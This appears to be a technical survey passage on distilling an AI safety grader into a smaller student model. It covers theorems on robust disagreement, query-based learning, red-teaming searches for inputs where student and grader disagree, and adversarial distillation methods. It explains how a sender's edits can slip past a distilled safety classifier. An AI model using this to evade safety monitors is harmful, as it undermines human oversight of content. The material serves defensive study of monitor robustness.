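Being able to ask the grader about any input can help a lot, but mainly when the developer can search all the permitted edits of a message for one on which the grader and its teacher disagree. Asking the grader about one edit at a time is often far too slow.

How much a developer can find out about the grader depends on their access. Someone with only a stored dataset sees the grader's verdicts on just those messages. Someone who can still run the grader can make membership queries, choosing any input and getting the grader's verdict on it. Someone who has the grader's weights can also inspect how it computes its verdicts.

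Membership queries, in which a learner chooses an input and asks for its label, have a mixed reputation in machine learning. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* describes a 1992 experiment on handwritten characters in which people answered a learner's queries, and many of the images looked meaningless to them. A grader is a program, so it returns a verdict on any string, and because the student is meant to imitate the grader, that verdict is the right answer even when the string is gibberish.

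### What the grader's weights add

In *Towards a theory of model distillation*, Boix-Adserà (2024) studies PAC-distillation, in which the developer has full access to the grader and a random sample of unlabelled messages. The only unknown is how often each message occurs.

The main theorem covers perfect distillation, where the student class can match every possible grader as closely as desired, given enough inputs. If the possible inputs can be listed one after another, as strings of text can, then

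log(1/δ) / ε inputs are enough.

With ε and δ both at 0.01, the formula gives 461 messages. This number doesn't depend on the VC dimension, and the result holds even for student classes that nobody could learn from labelled examples alone.

In the proof for text, there are finitely many messages up to any given length, and perfect distillation implies that some student matches the grader on all of them. The learner draws 461 messages and returns a student that matches the grader on every message up to the length of the longest one drawn. With 99% confidence, at most 1% of future messages are longer.

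This learner uses only the grader's verdicts, so unlimited membership queries would work as well as access to its weights. But it needs a verdict on every possible message up to the chosen length, which no computer could collect. Perfect distillation is also a very strong condition. If messages have a maximum length, it means the student class already contains an exact copy of every possible grader, and the learner needs no sample.

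A small student usually can't copy its grader exactly, and when it can't, knowing the grader may help much less. Boix-Adserà proves this with a grader that labels everything "safe" and inputs that come in pairs. Every student in the class wrongly flags exactly one input from each pair, so the best student flags the rarer input in each. The grader's weights don't show which input is rarer. With a million pairs and ε = 0.01, the learner needs at least 500,000 inputs.

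These guarantees all concern average disagreement, and no robust version appears to have been published. But the proof extends to robust disagreement if every message has finitely many permitted edits, although Boix-Adserà doesn't discuss this. The learner would return a student that matches the grader on all messages up to the length of the longest permitted edit of any sampled message, and the same 461 messages would be enough.

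If a sender can add text without limit, the guarantee can fail completely. Suppose the grader passes every message, and each student flags all messages longer than its own cutoff. The developer can make the average disagreement as small as they like by choosing a student with a high enough cutoff. But a sender can pad any message past that cutoff, so every student has a robust disagreement of 100%.

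Access to the teacher's weights can also reduce the computation needed. Boix-Adserà gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a network that computes a small decision tree and whose internal features represent each step of the tree in a simple linear way. When the inputs are uniformly random bits, the algorithm recovers an equivalent tree. The best earlier method, which used only queries, needed slightly more than polynomial time. An equivalent tree has no robust disagreement with the network under any perturbation set, but a safety grader is unlikely to compute a small decision tree.

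### What random examples can miss

For almost every class of classifiers, recorded verdicts alone are not enough to guarantee low robust disagreement. Gourdeau and colleagues proved that if a sender can flip a single bit, almost no class can be learned under every distribution from a number of random examples that grows no faster than some power of the input length n. The only exceptions are classes with one classifier, or with two that differ on every input.

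That theorem allows very unnatural distributions, such as ones where two features almost always occur together. Gourdeau and colleagues therefore also studied inputs made of uniformly random bits and a very simple grader, called a monotone conjunction, which outputs "unsafe" only when every feature on a list is present.

Suppose there are two possible graders, each of which flags a message only if it contains all 40 features on a list, and the two lists don't overlap. A random message has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of containing every feature on a given list. Both graders would almost certainly label all of a million random messages "safe", so the developer couldn't tell which grader had labelled them.

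A sender who can flip 20 bits can take any message that already contains at least 20 features from one list and add the rest. One grader then outputs "unsafe" while the other still outputs "safe". About 81% of messages contain at least half of one list or the other. When the two graders disagree, any student must disagree with at least one of them, so its robust disagreement with one of the two is at least 40%.

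The number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 2^ρ, where ρ is the number of bits the sender can flip. 2^ρ is about a thousand for ρ = 10 and about a trillion for ρ = 40. If ρ is at most a fixed multiple of log n, then 2^ρ is at most a power of n, and Gourdeau and colleagues showed that learning is feasible. Short lists produce enough "unsafe" examples to learn from, and a sender with few flips can rarely complete a long list. Once ρ grows faster than log n, no polynomial number of examples is enough.

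The positive result also holds for other distributions, as long as flipping one bit never changes an input's probability by more than a fixed factor. Real text doesn't meet this condition, because changing one word can turn a common message into one that nobody would send.

### Asking about one message at a time

For monotone conjunctions, membership queries solve the problem. The developer starts with a message that contains every feature, which the grader must label "unsafe". They remove one feature at a time and ask for a verdict each time. If the verdict changes to "safe", that feature is on the list. With 1,000 features, this takes 1,000 queries, or about five minutes at the 3.4 verdicts a second that da Cruz Filho and colleagues measured. The result is an exact copy of the grader, so its robust disagreement is zero however many bits the sender can flip.

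This works because the developer already knows one unsafe message. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* considers general conjunctions, which can require some features to be present and others to be absent. If such a rule depends on 40 features, only one of about a trillion settings of those features gives "unsafe", and each query tests one setting.

The paper proves that, on uniformly random bits, a learner with 2^ρ random examples and 2^(ρ−1) membership queries can still have an expected robust disagreement of at least 15/256, or about 6%, for some conjunction. For ρ = 40, the 2^39 queries would take about 5,100 years at 3.4 verdicts a second.

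The result covers local membership queries, which let the developer ask only about inputs within some distance of a training example. It holds however large that distance is, so letting the developer ask about any input doesn't remove the problem. The paper leaves open whether local queries are enough for monotone conjunctions, where the message containing every feature may be too far from the training data to ask about.

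The combination lock is hard for the developer because "unsafe" settings are extremely rare. But a sender who already knows the combination can reach one from more than half of all messages by changing 20 of the 40 features. Robust disagreement assumes such a sender. A sender who could only test messages one by one would have to search for the combination just as the developer does.

A single unsafe example would also be enough to open the lock. The developer could flip each of its features in turn, see which flips change the verdict, and recover the whole rule in n queries. Most real datasets of verdicts contain many unsafe messages, so this lower bound may be too pessimistic for a grader with one simple rule. But a real grader can have many separate reasons for its verdicts, and the same difficulty applies to any reason that never appears in the data.

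### Searching a whole region

A local equivalence query checks whether the student and the grader agree on every input within a given distance of a training message, and returns a counterexample if they don't. With 1,000-bit inputs and a distance of 20 flips, one query covers about 3 × 10⁴¹ inputs. In the lock example, if the student still labels everything "safe", a query around any message with at least half of the required settings returns an input that opens the lock.

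For general conjunctions, *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* gives an efficient algorithm:

1. Start with a student that requires every feature to be both present and absent, so it never outputs "unsafe".
2. For each training message that the grader labels "unsafe", delete every requirement that the message violates.
3. Make a local equivalence query around each training message. If the answer is a counterexample, delete the requirements it violates and ask again.

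The student never drops a requirement that the grader has, so every counterexample is an input that the grader labels "unsafe" and the student labels "safe". Each one removes at least one of the 2n requirements, so there can be at most 2n counterexamples. Once the student agrees with the grader around a message, later deletions can't undo that, so the developer never has to check the message again.

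With 1,000 features and ε = δ = 0.01, about 110,000 training messages and 112,000 queries are enough for every distribution and any number of flips. Random examples alone fail even against a single flip.

The developer's queries must cover as many changes as the sender can make, though. Suppose a sender can add five features, but the queries cover at most four changes. One possible grader flags messages that contain all of features 1 to 5, and another also requires feature 6. If ordinary messages contain none of these features, both graders output "safe" on every message within four changes of an ordinary one, so the developer can't tell them apart with any number of these queries. A sender who adds features 1 to 5 makes them disagree on every message. If the grader is equally likely to be either one, any student therefore has an expected robust disagreement of at least 50%.

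The same argument applies to linear rules and most other useful classes. It relies on an unfavourable distribution, so a shorter search may still help on a particular set of real messages, though it can't give a guarantee that holds for all distributions.

### Red-teaming as an imperfect search

Nobody can run an exact local equivalence query on a large language model over an enormous set of edits. The closest practical substitute is red-teaming, in which people or programs look for inputs that make a system fail. To imitate a local equivalence query, a red team would edit a training message, run both the student and the grader on the result, and report any edit on which their verdicts differ.

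Calling the grader on every edit is slower than ordinary red-teaming, which often assumes that edits don't change the correct verdict. But it ensures that every reported disagreement is real.

A red team that finds no disagreement may have missed one, whereas an exact query that found none would prove that none exists. Random edits soon turn up a disagreement if one permitted edit in a thousand causes one, but they have almost no chance if only one in 10⁴¹ does. A search guided by the student's errors or the grader's weights might still succeed, but if it failed, a disagreement could still exist.

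In the algorithm for conjunctions, an imperfect red team can only make the developer stop too early, which leaves some unnecessary requirements in the student. It can't make the developer delete a necessary one. A red team that tries only misspellings also searches too small a distance, so its results provide little evidence about a sender who can add whole sentences.

### Applying the 2026 theorems to disagreement

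The 2026 theorems on voting give bounds on robust risk. Robust risk equals robust disagreement only if the grader's verdict is constant on each perturbation set. A change of variables removes that restriction. None of the papers states this consequence for distillation, but it follows from their theorems in a few steps.

For each student h, we define a disagreement function that equals 1 on inputs where h differs from the grader and 0 where they agree. If we label every training message 0, the function's robust risk is the probability that some permitted edit of a message gets the value 1, which is the robust disagreement of h.

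In the toy example, a perfect copy of the grader had a robust risk of 10%. In the new problem its robust risk is 0%, because its disagreement function is 0 everywhere. For the student with cut-off 0.61, the disagreement function is 1 only between the two cut-offs. The robust risk of that function is 11%, the same as the student's robust disagreement.

The class of disagreement functions has the same VC dimension as the class of students. On any fixed set of inputs, the grader's verdicts are fixed, so replacing students with disagreement functions flips the same positions in every pattern of labels. All patterns are therefore possible after the replacement exactly when they were all possible before it. Hanneke and Shaeiri use the same observation in their proof. If the class of students has dual VC dimension d*, the class of disagreement functions can have a different one, but it is at most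 2d* + 1, so the vote needs at most a constant factor more students.

The developer can also turn the result back into a usable student by taking the students' majority vote. The majority of the disagreement functions equals 1 exactly when most students differ from the grader, and so when their vote differs from it. The developer can deploy this vote without calling the grader on new messages.

This step is needed because the new problem has a useless solution. The function that is always 0 makes no errors, but the only classifier it corresponds to is the grader. The learners for the realizable case avoid this solution because they return majority votes of students.

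If some student in the class agrees with the grader on every permitted edit, the number of training messages that suffices is therefore, up to a constant factor,

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε.

Here ε bounds the robust disagreement, and the grader's verdict may vary freely within U(x).

In the agnostic case, Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner sets its own cut-off for the vote. When every label is 0, it could set the cut-off so high that it almost never reports a disagreement, and the developer couldn't turn that rule into a student without calling the grader. Montasser's agnostic learner returns a majority vote of majority votes, so its guarantee does carry over. It needs at most the classical agnostic number of examples times the squared logarithm of the sample size.

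As with robust risk, the guarantee compares the vote only with the best single student in the class.

For linear graders, the change of variables improves on an earlier bound. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* shows that if a sender can move inputs by a fixed distance, about n³/ε examples are enough to find a linear student with low robust disagreement, where n is the number of features. A vote of linear students needs only about n/ε. With 1,000 features, that reduces the bound by a factor of about a million, ignoring constants, but the vote would need about 1,000 students.

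All of this assumes that training can find a student that agrees with the grader on the whole perturbation set of each training message. For small sets, membership queries are enough. With 100,000 messages and 18 paraphrases each, the developer needs 1.8 million verdicts, or about six days of grading at 3.4 verdicts a second. If each message has 10⁹⁰ possible endings, there are too many to query one by one, and the developer would need something like an exact local equivalence query.

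The extra verdicts also make this compatible with the impossibility results for random examples. For example, random messages never separated the grader that flags weapons from the student that flags threats, but the grader's verdict on one message with the threat removed does. A single student from a fixed class can still fail, as in the six-request example.

### When the permitted edits are unknown

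So far we have assumed that the developer knows which edits a sender can make. For real attacks, the developer may have no list of possible edits, only an attack program or a team that produces successful ones. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies what a learner can do with only an attack procedure.

They first assume a perfect procedure that takes a classifier and a labelled message, and either confirms that the classifier is correct on every permitted edit or returns an edit the classifier gets wrong. The learner never sees the set of permitted edits itself.

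Whether learning is possible then depends on the Littlestone dimension, L, which is the number of mistakes an opponent can force even the best learner to make in the following game. The opponent shows the learner one input at a time, the learner predicts its label, and the opponent announces the correct label. The opponent may choose the labels as the game goes on, provided some classifier in the class fits all of them.

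For a class of thresholds with 1,024 possible cut-offs, L is 10. Each time, the opponent asks about the middle of the remaining range and declares the prediction wrong, which halves the number of possible cut-offs. If the cut-off can be any real number, the opponent can repeat this forever, so L is infinite, although the VC dimension is still 1.

Montasser and colleagues proved that a class is robustly learnable with a perfect attack procedure, for every perturbation set, if and only if L is finite. Their simplest learner is similar to adversarial training:

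1. Run the attack on the current classifier for each training message.
2. Whenever the attack returns a successful edit, add the edit to the data with the original message's label and update the classifier.
3. Stop after a full pass through the messages in which no attack succeeds.

The updates follow the best strategy for Littlestone's game, so the learner makes at most L of them in the realizable case. Up to constant factors, it needs (L + log(1/δ))/ε messages and L times as many calls to the attack. For the 1,024 cut-offs, with ε = δ = 0.01, that is about 1,500 messages and 15,000 calls.

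For many classes, L is much larger than d. Montasser and colleagues therefore gave a second learner. The number of messages it needs doesn't depend on L, but it could make a number of attack calls exponential in d and d*. Montasser's 2026 bagging result reduces those calls to L times a polynomial in d and d*. Some dependence on L is unavoidable, because for thresholds any learner may need a number of calls proportional to L, even if it knows exactly how often each message occurs.

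The attack in this model looks for edits that receive a different label from the original message, so the guarantee concerns robust risk. The same change of variables adapts the guarantee to disagreement, because flipping fixed verdicts doesn't change the Littlestone dimension either. The attack would then have to look for edits on which the student and the grader disagree, and the learner would add each edit with the grader's verdict on it.

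L is always finite on a computer, because it can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible students. The student of Jeon and colleagues has 150 million parameters at 16 bits each, so its L is at most 2.4 billion. Learning is possible in principle, but there could be as many as 2.4 billion successful attacks before the student is guaranteed to be correct on all the edits.

It may be more useful to limit how finely an attacker can choose inputs. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* considers attackers who can use a counterexample only if the student and grader also disagree on everything within a distance τ of it. For thresholds between 0 and 1 with τ = 0.001, the Littlestone dimension falls from infinity to 8. But the student may still disagree with the grader in regions too narrow to contain such a counterexample.

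Real attack programs are imperfect, and the guarantee for them is weaker. If an attacker doesn't adapt, Montasser and colleagues can train a classifier that withstands most of its future attacks, using a number of messages and attack calls roughly proportional to L. A different attacker, or the same one after studying the new student, could still succeed often.

They also consider a classifier that keeps learning while in use. If the operator discovers every successful attack and its correct label, and updates the classifier each time, at most L attacks can succeed. This again assumes that some classifier in the class withstands every permitted edit. A company could look for the equivalent disagreements by running the slow grader over its message logs, but any harmful message it found this way would already have got through.

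## Can a small student be robust, and does a robust teacher help?

A small student can learn to agree with its teacher on adversarially chosen inputs only if some setting of its weights produces that agreement. If none does, more data won't help. A robust teacher helps some students and harms others. In recent image experiments, whether it helped or harmed depended mostly on how confident the teacher was about examples that the student was too small to learn.

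### Too little data or too small a student

More data can bring a learner closer to R, the lowest robust risk in its class, but lowering R requires a different class.

Suppose the grader in the toy example outputs "unsafe" only between 0.6 and 0.98. The best threshold student has its cut-off at 0.6 and disagrees with the grader on the top 2% of messages. A sender who can move x by 0.05 can reach that region from any message above 0.93, so the robust disagreement is 7%, the lowest any threshold student can achieve. An interval student has one more adjustable number and can match the grader exactly.

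A vote among models can sometimes have capacity that the individual models lack, as in the six-request example, but the 2026 theorems don't guarantee this. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that bagging may be another way of making a model larger, though they don't prove that the two are equivalent.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that a model needs many parameters to fit noisy data smoothly. Suppose a student outputs a score between −1 and 1 whose sign is its verdict. Its Lipschitz constant, Lip, is the most the score can change per unit of distance the input moves. If a message scores 1, a sender has to move it by at least 1/Lip to flip the verdict.

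Let p be the number of parameters and m the number of training examples. Let D_eff be the effective dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which inputs vary, and scale the inputs so that their length is about 1. If the labels contain random noise and the student's training error is clearly below the noise level, then, up to constants and logarithms,

Lip ≥ √(m × D_eff / p).

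For example, with 100,000 training messages and an effective dimension of 1,000, m × D_eff is 100 million. A student with 100 million parameters must then have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 1. With 10 million parameters, the minimum is √10, or about 3.2. For a message with a score of 1, smoothness could protect against moves of up to 1 in the larger student but only 0.32 in the smaller one.

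The proof counts how many functions could fit random labels:

1. A smooth function of many independent coordinates is nearly constant on almost all inputs. If the labels are +1 and −1 at random, a given function therefore fits all m of them with probability at most about e^(−m × D_eff / Lip²).
2. A class with p parameters behaves roughly like e^p separate functions.
3. The chance that any of them fits is at most about e^(p − m × D_eff / Lip²). This is tiny unless Lip² is at least about m × D_eff / p.

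The law can't be much stronger, because about m × D_eff parameters are enough for a smooth fit. With that many, the student can store every training message and put a smooth bump with the right label around each one.

The first step relies on isoperimetry, a form of the concentration effect that made random bits vulnerable. Later papers relaxed the law's assumptions. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes a restriction on weight size for small networks, and *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) covers a broader family of input distributions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) covers any distribution on a bounded region, but its general limit is only about m^(1/D_eff), which is 1.01 in the example above and hardly a constraint.

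The law still applies to distilled networks. Bubeck and Sellke showed that when a small network is made by keeping only some of a larger network's weights, the larger network's size can improve the trade-off by at most a logarithmic factor.

The law also gives no lower limit on robust disagreement, because it bounds only the steepest slope of the student's score, which may occur far from any message a sender can reach. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small.

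They also compared the law with earlier experiments on 60,000 handwritten digits. If the effective dimension is between 15 and 150, as they assumed, the law requires 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. They call this comparison highly speculative. Nobody knows the right effective dimension for messages to a chatbot.

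### Do a grader's fixed verdicts count as noise?

If a grader always gives the same verdict on the same message, the labels have no noise, so the original law doesn't apply. Suppose the grader is a linear rule on 1,000 features and every ordinary message is at least 0.1 from the rule's decision boundary. A linear student with about 1,000 parameters can then fit all 100,000 verdicts with a Lipschitz constant of 10. If the law applied, the constant would have to be at least 316.

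A grader that samples its output produces noisy verdicts. Storing one verdict per message doesn't remove the noise, because similar messages still get different verdicts by chance. The full law multiplies the limit by ε/σ, where σ² is the variance of the noise and ε is how far the training error falls below that variance. If the grader gives its less likely verdict 2% of the time, σ is 0.28 on the scale from −1 to 1. For a student that fits every stored verdict perfectly, ε equals σ², so the factor is also 0.28, which lowers the limit for the student with 10 million parameters from 3.2 to about 0.9.

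A different version of the law covers fixed verdicts when the student is too small to copy the grader. In place of noise, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, assume that every classifier in the class has an error rate of at least R*. For distillation, R* is the lowest average disagreement that any student in the class can achieve. If a student's training disagreement is below R* by at least ε, then the average distance an input has to move to change the student's verdict is at most on the order of

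(1/ε) × √(p / (m × D_eff)).

For example, if R* is 6% and the student disagrees with 1% of its training verdicts, ε is 5%. Cutting the parameters tenfold lowers the limit by a factor of 3.2. The formula shows how stability scales but doesn't give a usable distance, because it has an unspecified constant, which von Berg and colleagues multiply by 3/ε, or 60 here.

This version applies only to students that have memorised some of their training verdicts. A developer can check for memorisation by comparing training disagreement with held-out disagreement. Held-out disagreement can't be much below R*, so if training disagreement is about the same, the student hasn't fitted the training data closely enough for the law to apply. Bubeck and Sellke likewise point out that stopping training early could avoid their law.

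Von Berg and colleagues trained networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 to at least 99% training accuracy. It took larger changes to the image to alter the predictions of wider networks, though the gain levelled off. The size of these changes measures how stable a network's own prediction is, so it doesn't directly measure a student's agreement with a grader.

*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) proves that methods that fit their training data almost perfectly can't reach the best possible robustness when predicting a smooth quantity. More training data can even make these methods less robust.

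### From smoothness to errors on new inputs

Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to errors on new inputs under attack. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, made a partial connection. Suppose a sender can move inputs by up to r, and measure errors by the squared difference between score and label. If a student fits its training data perfectly, its robust training error is at most (Lip × r)². Its robust error on new inputs is at least σ², because nobody can predict the noise. The gap between them is therefore at least

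σ² − (Lip × r)².

With σ² = 0.1 and Lip × r = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.09. A smooth student can therefore look robust on its training data and do much worse on new messages. A grader's verdicts are fixed, so σ² is zero and the formula does not guarantee a gap.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, proved a capacity limit that holds even without noise. If inputs with different labels are well separated, a network with about m × D_eff parameters (again 100 million in the example) can fit all its training inputs robustly. But to achieve low robust risk on new inputs, a network may need a number of parameters that grows exponentially with the dimension, even when a linear rule classifies every unaltered input correctly.

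For example, suppose each of the roughly one million corners of a 20-dimensional cube is labeled "safe" or "unsafe", and an extra coordinate is slightly above zero for unsafe corners and slightly below zero for safe ones. A linear rule based on this coordinate classifies every unaltered input correctly, but a sender who can change that coordinate slightly can fool the rule on every input.

The corners are far apart, so a robust classifier exists, but it has to encode each corner's label separately. A class that contains such a classifier for every possible labelling shatters the million corners, so its VC dimension is at least a million. With 1,000 input dimensions, the VC dimension would be at least 2^1000. The VC dimension of ordinary networks grows only polynomially with the number of parameters, so the network would have to be impossibly large. Li and colleagues also showed that if the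 inputs lie on a lower-dimensional surface, the exponent depends on the surface's dimension.

This result does not rule out a student that agrees with its grader on adversarial inputs. If the grader is the linear rule itself, a linear student can copy it perfectly. Changing the last coordinate then flips both verdicts, so the student has a robust risk of 100% but a robust disagreement of 0%. If the grader instead gives a constant verdict around each corner, it is a robust network of ordinary size, and a student as large as the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 could copy it exactly. No theorem establishes how much smaller than its grader a student can be.

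### What each distillation loss penalises

Adversarial distillation combines distillation with adversarial training, so the student learns from a teacher's outputs on altered inputs. The methods differ in which outputs they compare.

Let s(x) and t(x) be the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to the possible verdicts on x. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(s, t), measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero only if they are equal. The cross-entropy, CE(s(x), y), is low when the student gives a high probability to the label y. If there are no human labels, y can be the teacher's verdict on x. Leaving out a setting that softens the probabilities, ordinary distillation minimises

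λ × CE(s(x), y) + (1 − λ) × KL(s(x), t(x)),

where λ sets the balance between the two parts. Adversarially robust distillation (ARD), which Goldblum and colleagues introduced in 2020, minimises

λ × CE(s(x), y) + (1 − λ) × KL(s(z), t(x)),

where z is the edit in U(x) with the highest CE(s(z), y). Robust soft label adversarial distillation (RSLAD), which Zi and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces the label with the teacher's probabilities throughout. It minimises

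(1 − λ) × KL(s(x), t(x)) + λ × KL(s(z), t(x)),

where z is the edit with the highest KL(s(z), t(x)). The search for z therefore also uses the teacher's output on the original message only.

ARD and RSLAD both compare the student's output on the edited message with the teacher's output on the original, so they penalise a form of robust risk. When an edit changes the teacher's verdict, both losses train the student to disagree with the teacher on the edited message, as RERM does.

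To penalise disagreement on adversarially chosen inputs, the loss has to use KL(s(z), t(z)), the divergence between the student's and teacher's outputs, with the input z chosen to maximise it. Adaptive adversarial distillation (AdaAD; Huang et al., 2023) does this.

| Method | Student's output on | Teacher's output on | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | x | x | average disagreement |
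| ARD and RSLAD | worst edit z | x | robust risk |
| AdaAD | worst edit z | z | robust disagreement |

AdaAD has to run the teacher on every edit it tries. With ten edits per message, one pass over 100,000 messages takes a million calls to the teacher, or about three and a half days at 3.4 verdicts a second, and training usually takes many passes.

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*, found that as a student becomes more robust, the altered images that fool it also fool its teacher more often. Their method therefore gives the teacher less weight on those images and relies more on the student's output for the unaltered image. This makes sense if the goal is the correct label, but a student meant to imitate a grader should copy the grader's verdict on z even when that verdict is wrong.

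### Matching slopes as well as verdicts

Ordinary distillation constrains the student only at the training messages. Suppose each message is a number x and the grader's score is x − 0.6, where a positive score means "unsafe". A training message at x = 0.5 scores −0.1. A student can match that score but have a slope of 5 instead of the grader's 1, so its verdict changes at 0.52 instead of 0.6. If a sender moves the message from 0.5 to 0.55, the student outputs "unsafe" while the grader still outputs "safe".

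If the student matches both the teacher's score and its slope at x, and both scores are straight lines near x, the two models agree throughout that neighbourhood. With many features, the slope becomes the input gradient, which gives the rate of change in every direction. Matching scores on 100,000 messages imposes 100,000 conditions, and matching gradients in 1,000 directions at each message adds 100 million more. A small student may not have enough parameters to meet them all.

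In *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021) added a penalty for differences between the input gradients of the student's and teacher's losses. They proved that a student is at least as robust as its teacher if its whole training loss, including the penalty, is zero and both networks are linear over the range of permitted changes. They also bounded how far the two losses can differ when an input x is altered. The bound is the sum of the two losses at x, terms for how much each network curves near x, and the size of the change multiplied by the difference in gradients.

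In the experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the teacher labelled 59.4% of images correctly under an attack that changed each pixel by up to 0.003 of its range. A student trained by ordinary distillation got 1.5% right. Matching gradients raised that to 37.5% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 66.3% to 54.2%. A larger student reached 44.7% under the same attack, so capacity probably explains part of the remaining gap with the teacher.

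Ordinary distillation transfers some behaviour beyond the training inputs. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) altered images until they fooled a teacher. The same images fooled independently trained students 44.2% of the time, and students distilled from that teacher 48% to 52% of the time. If a grader has only two verdicts, a student fooled by the same edits as its teacher gives the same wrong verdict, so the higher rate counts as better agreement. But the effect was small, and it disappeared when the teacher's architecture was very different from the student's.

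Gradient matching is harder to use on text. A sender replaces whole words, and each replacement can be a large jump in the numerical space where gradients are defined. The student and grader may also split a message into different tokens, so their gradients don't line up. And the developer needs the grader's weights, not just its verdicts.

### Why a robust teacher can produce a fragile student

A more robust teacher often produces a less robust student. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace this to examples that the teacher can learn but the student can't.

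To find such examples, they trained 60 networks of each of four architectures on CIFAR-10, using six training methods and ten random starts. They called an image "unlearnable" for an architecture if all 60 networks got it wrong at the point in training when they were most robust. Of the 50,000 training images, the numbers were:

| Student architecture | Unlearnable images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 (smallest) | 8,979 | 18.0% |
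| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 10.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 3.4% |
| WideResNet-34-10 (largest) | 1,559 | 3.1% |

Larger networks learned most of the images that the smaller ones could not, so faulty images can't be the main cause of the smaller networks' failures. This is the clearest evidence here that small students lack capacity, although it concerns pixel changes, not text. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) offers the related explanation that training fits simple features first and ignores complex robust ones.

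Lee and Chung then proved how a teacher can make the problem worse. In their model, each input has one part that carries a signal about the label, and the other parts contain random noise. For most training examples, the student can use the signal. For a few, the signal is a feature to which the student can't respond at all. The theorem compares two teachers, both of them robust, and both confident and correct on the examples the student can learn:

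- **The good teacher** is completely uncertain about the unlearnable examples and gives each label a probability of one half.
- **The bad teacher** is confident and correct on the unlearnable examples too, because it can use the feature that the student can't.

The student learns the usable signal with either teacher. With the good teacher, the student's robust test error on learnable inputs approaches zero as the dimension grows, at least for a long stretch of training, but with the bad teacher it is at least about one half.

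This happens because training pushes the student's score on each example in proportion to the difference between the student's probability and the teacher's. When the student can't detect the signal in an example, its probability starts at about one half. The good teacher also gives one half, so there is almost no push. The bad teacher gives nearly 1, so the push continues, and the student can only raise its score by memorising the noise in that example. An attacker can then add the memorised noise to new inputs and overpower the real signal. In the theorem, a handful of unlearnable examples is enough to cause this.

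The proof assumes a simple two-layer student that is completely blind to one feature, so it shows a possible cause and not how often it occurs. The image experiments support it, however. When Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of the learnable training images with unlearnable ones, students of a confident teacher became much less robust, while those of an uncertain teacher hardly changed. The pattern also held for five distillation methods. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks:

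| Method | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.1% | 49.6% |
| IAD (the method of Zhu and colleagues) | 40.5% | 48.7% |
| RSLAD | 38.4% | 49.9% |
| AdaAD | 40.5% | 52.1% |
| IGDM (a gradient-matching method) | 43.9% | 52.7% |

Changing the teacher affected the student's robustness more than changing the method did. Across a collection of public models, more robust teachers tended to have less robust students. A better predictor of the student's robustness was the teacher's uncertainty on images that a single adversarially trained reference network had failed to learn.

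Someone distilling a safety grader usually can't choose a different teacher, because the student is meant to reproduce that grader's verdicts. Recorded "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts also resemble the bad teacher, because each puts full probability on one label. A developer could instead record the grader's probabilities, or soften the verdicts on messages that a small reference student can't learn. Softening would sacrifice some agreement on those messages to try to preserve it on the rest. Nobody seems to have tested this tradeoff on a safety grader.

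These 2026 figures also show that small image classifiers are still far from robust. The best student in the table labelled 85.3% of unaltered images correctly, but only 52.7% under attack. An attacker could therefore turn a correct answer into a wrong one on about a third of all images, even though the student had a well-chosen teacher and the attacker could make only small changes to pixel values.

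## What has been measured on students, graders and chosen inputs?

Researchers have measured worst-case disagreement between students and teachers on small images, but nobody appears to have published such a measurement for safety text. Papers on distilled safety graders instead report how well a student matches separate labels on a fixed test set. Other papers compare graders' judgments with people's and find that graders often do badly on text produced by an attack.

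### What a measurement can show

Testing on randomly drawn messages puts an upper limit on how often the student and its teacher disagree on average. If they agree on every one of 3,000 fresh messages, the disagreement rate is at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence.

A search for disagreements gives a lower limit on robust disagreement. Suppose a red team takes 1,000 random messages, tries many permitted edits of each, and finds a disagreement for 120 of them. A sender can then turn at least 12% of those messages into disagreements, and with 95% confidence the share for all messages is at least about 10%. A better search might have found disagreements for 500. If the red team finds none, the lower limit is zero, the same as without a search.

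An upper limit on robust disagreement requires a certificate, a proof that the student and the grader agree on every permitted edit of a message. If 70% of the messages in the sample have certificates and the search found disagreements for 12%, robust disagreement on that sample is between 12% and 30%.

When each message has few permitted edits, the developer can produce certificates by checking every edit. With 18 paraphrases per message, 3,000 fresh messages require 57,000 verdicts, including those on the originals. That takes under five hours at 3.4 verdicts a second. If the check finds no disagreement, the robust disagreement for those paraphrases is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence.

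For larger sets, a certificate has to cover edits that nobody has tried. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, studied when queries alone can show whether a classifier's verdict is constant on U(x). Their simplest example is a linear rule on two features. If the sender can change the features by a total of at most 1, the reachable inputs form a diamond. A linear rule that gives all four corners the same verdict gives that verdict to the whole diamond, so querying the corners is enough to show whether the verdict is constant.

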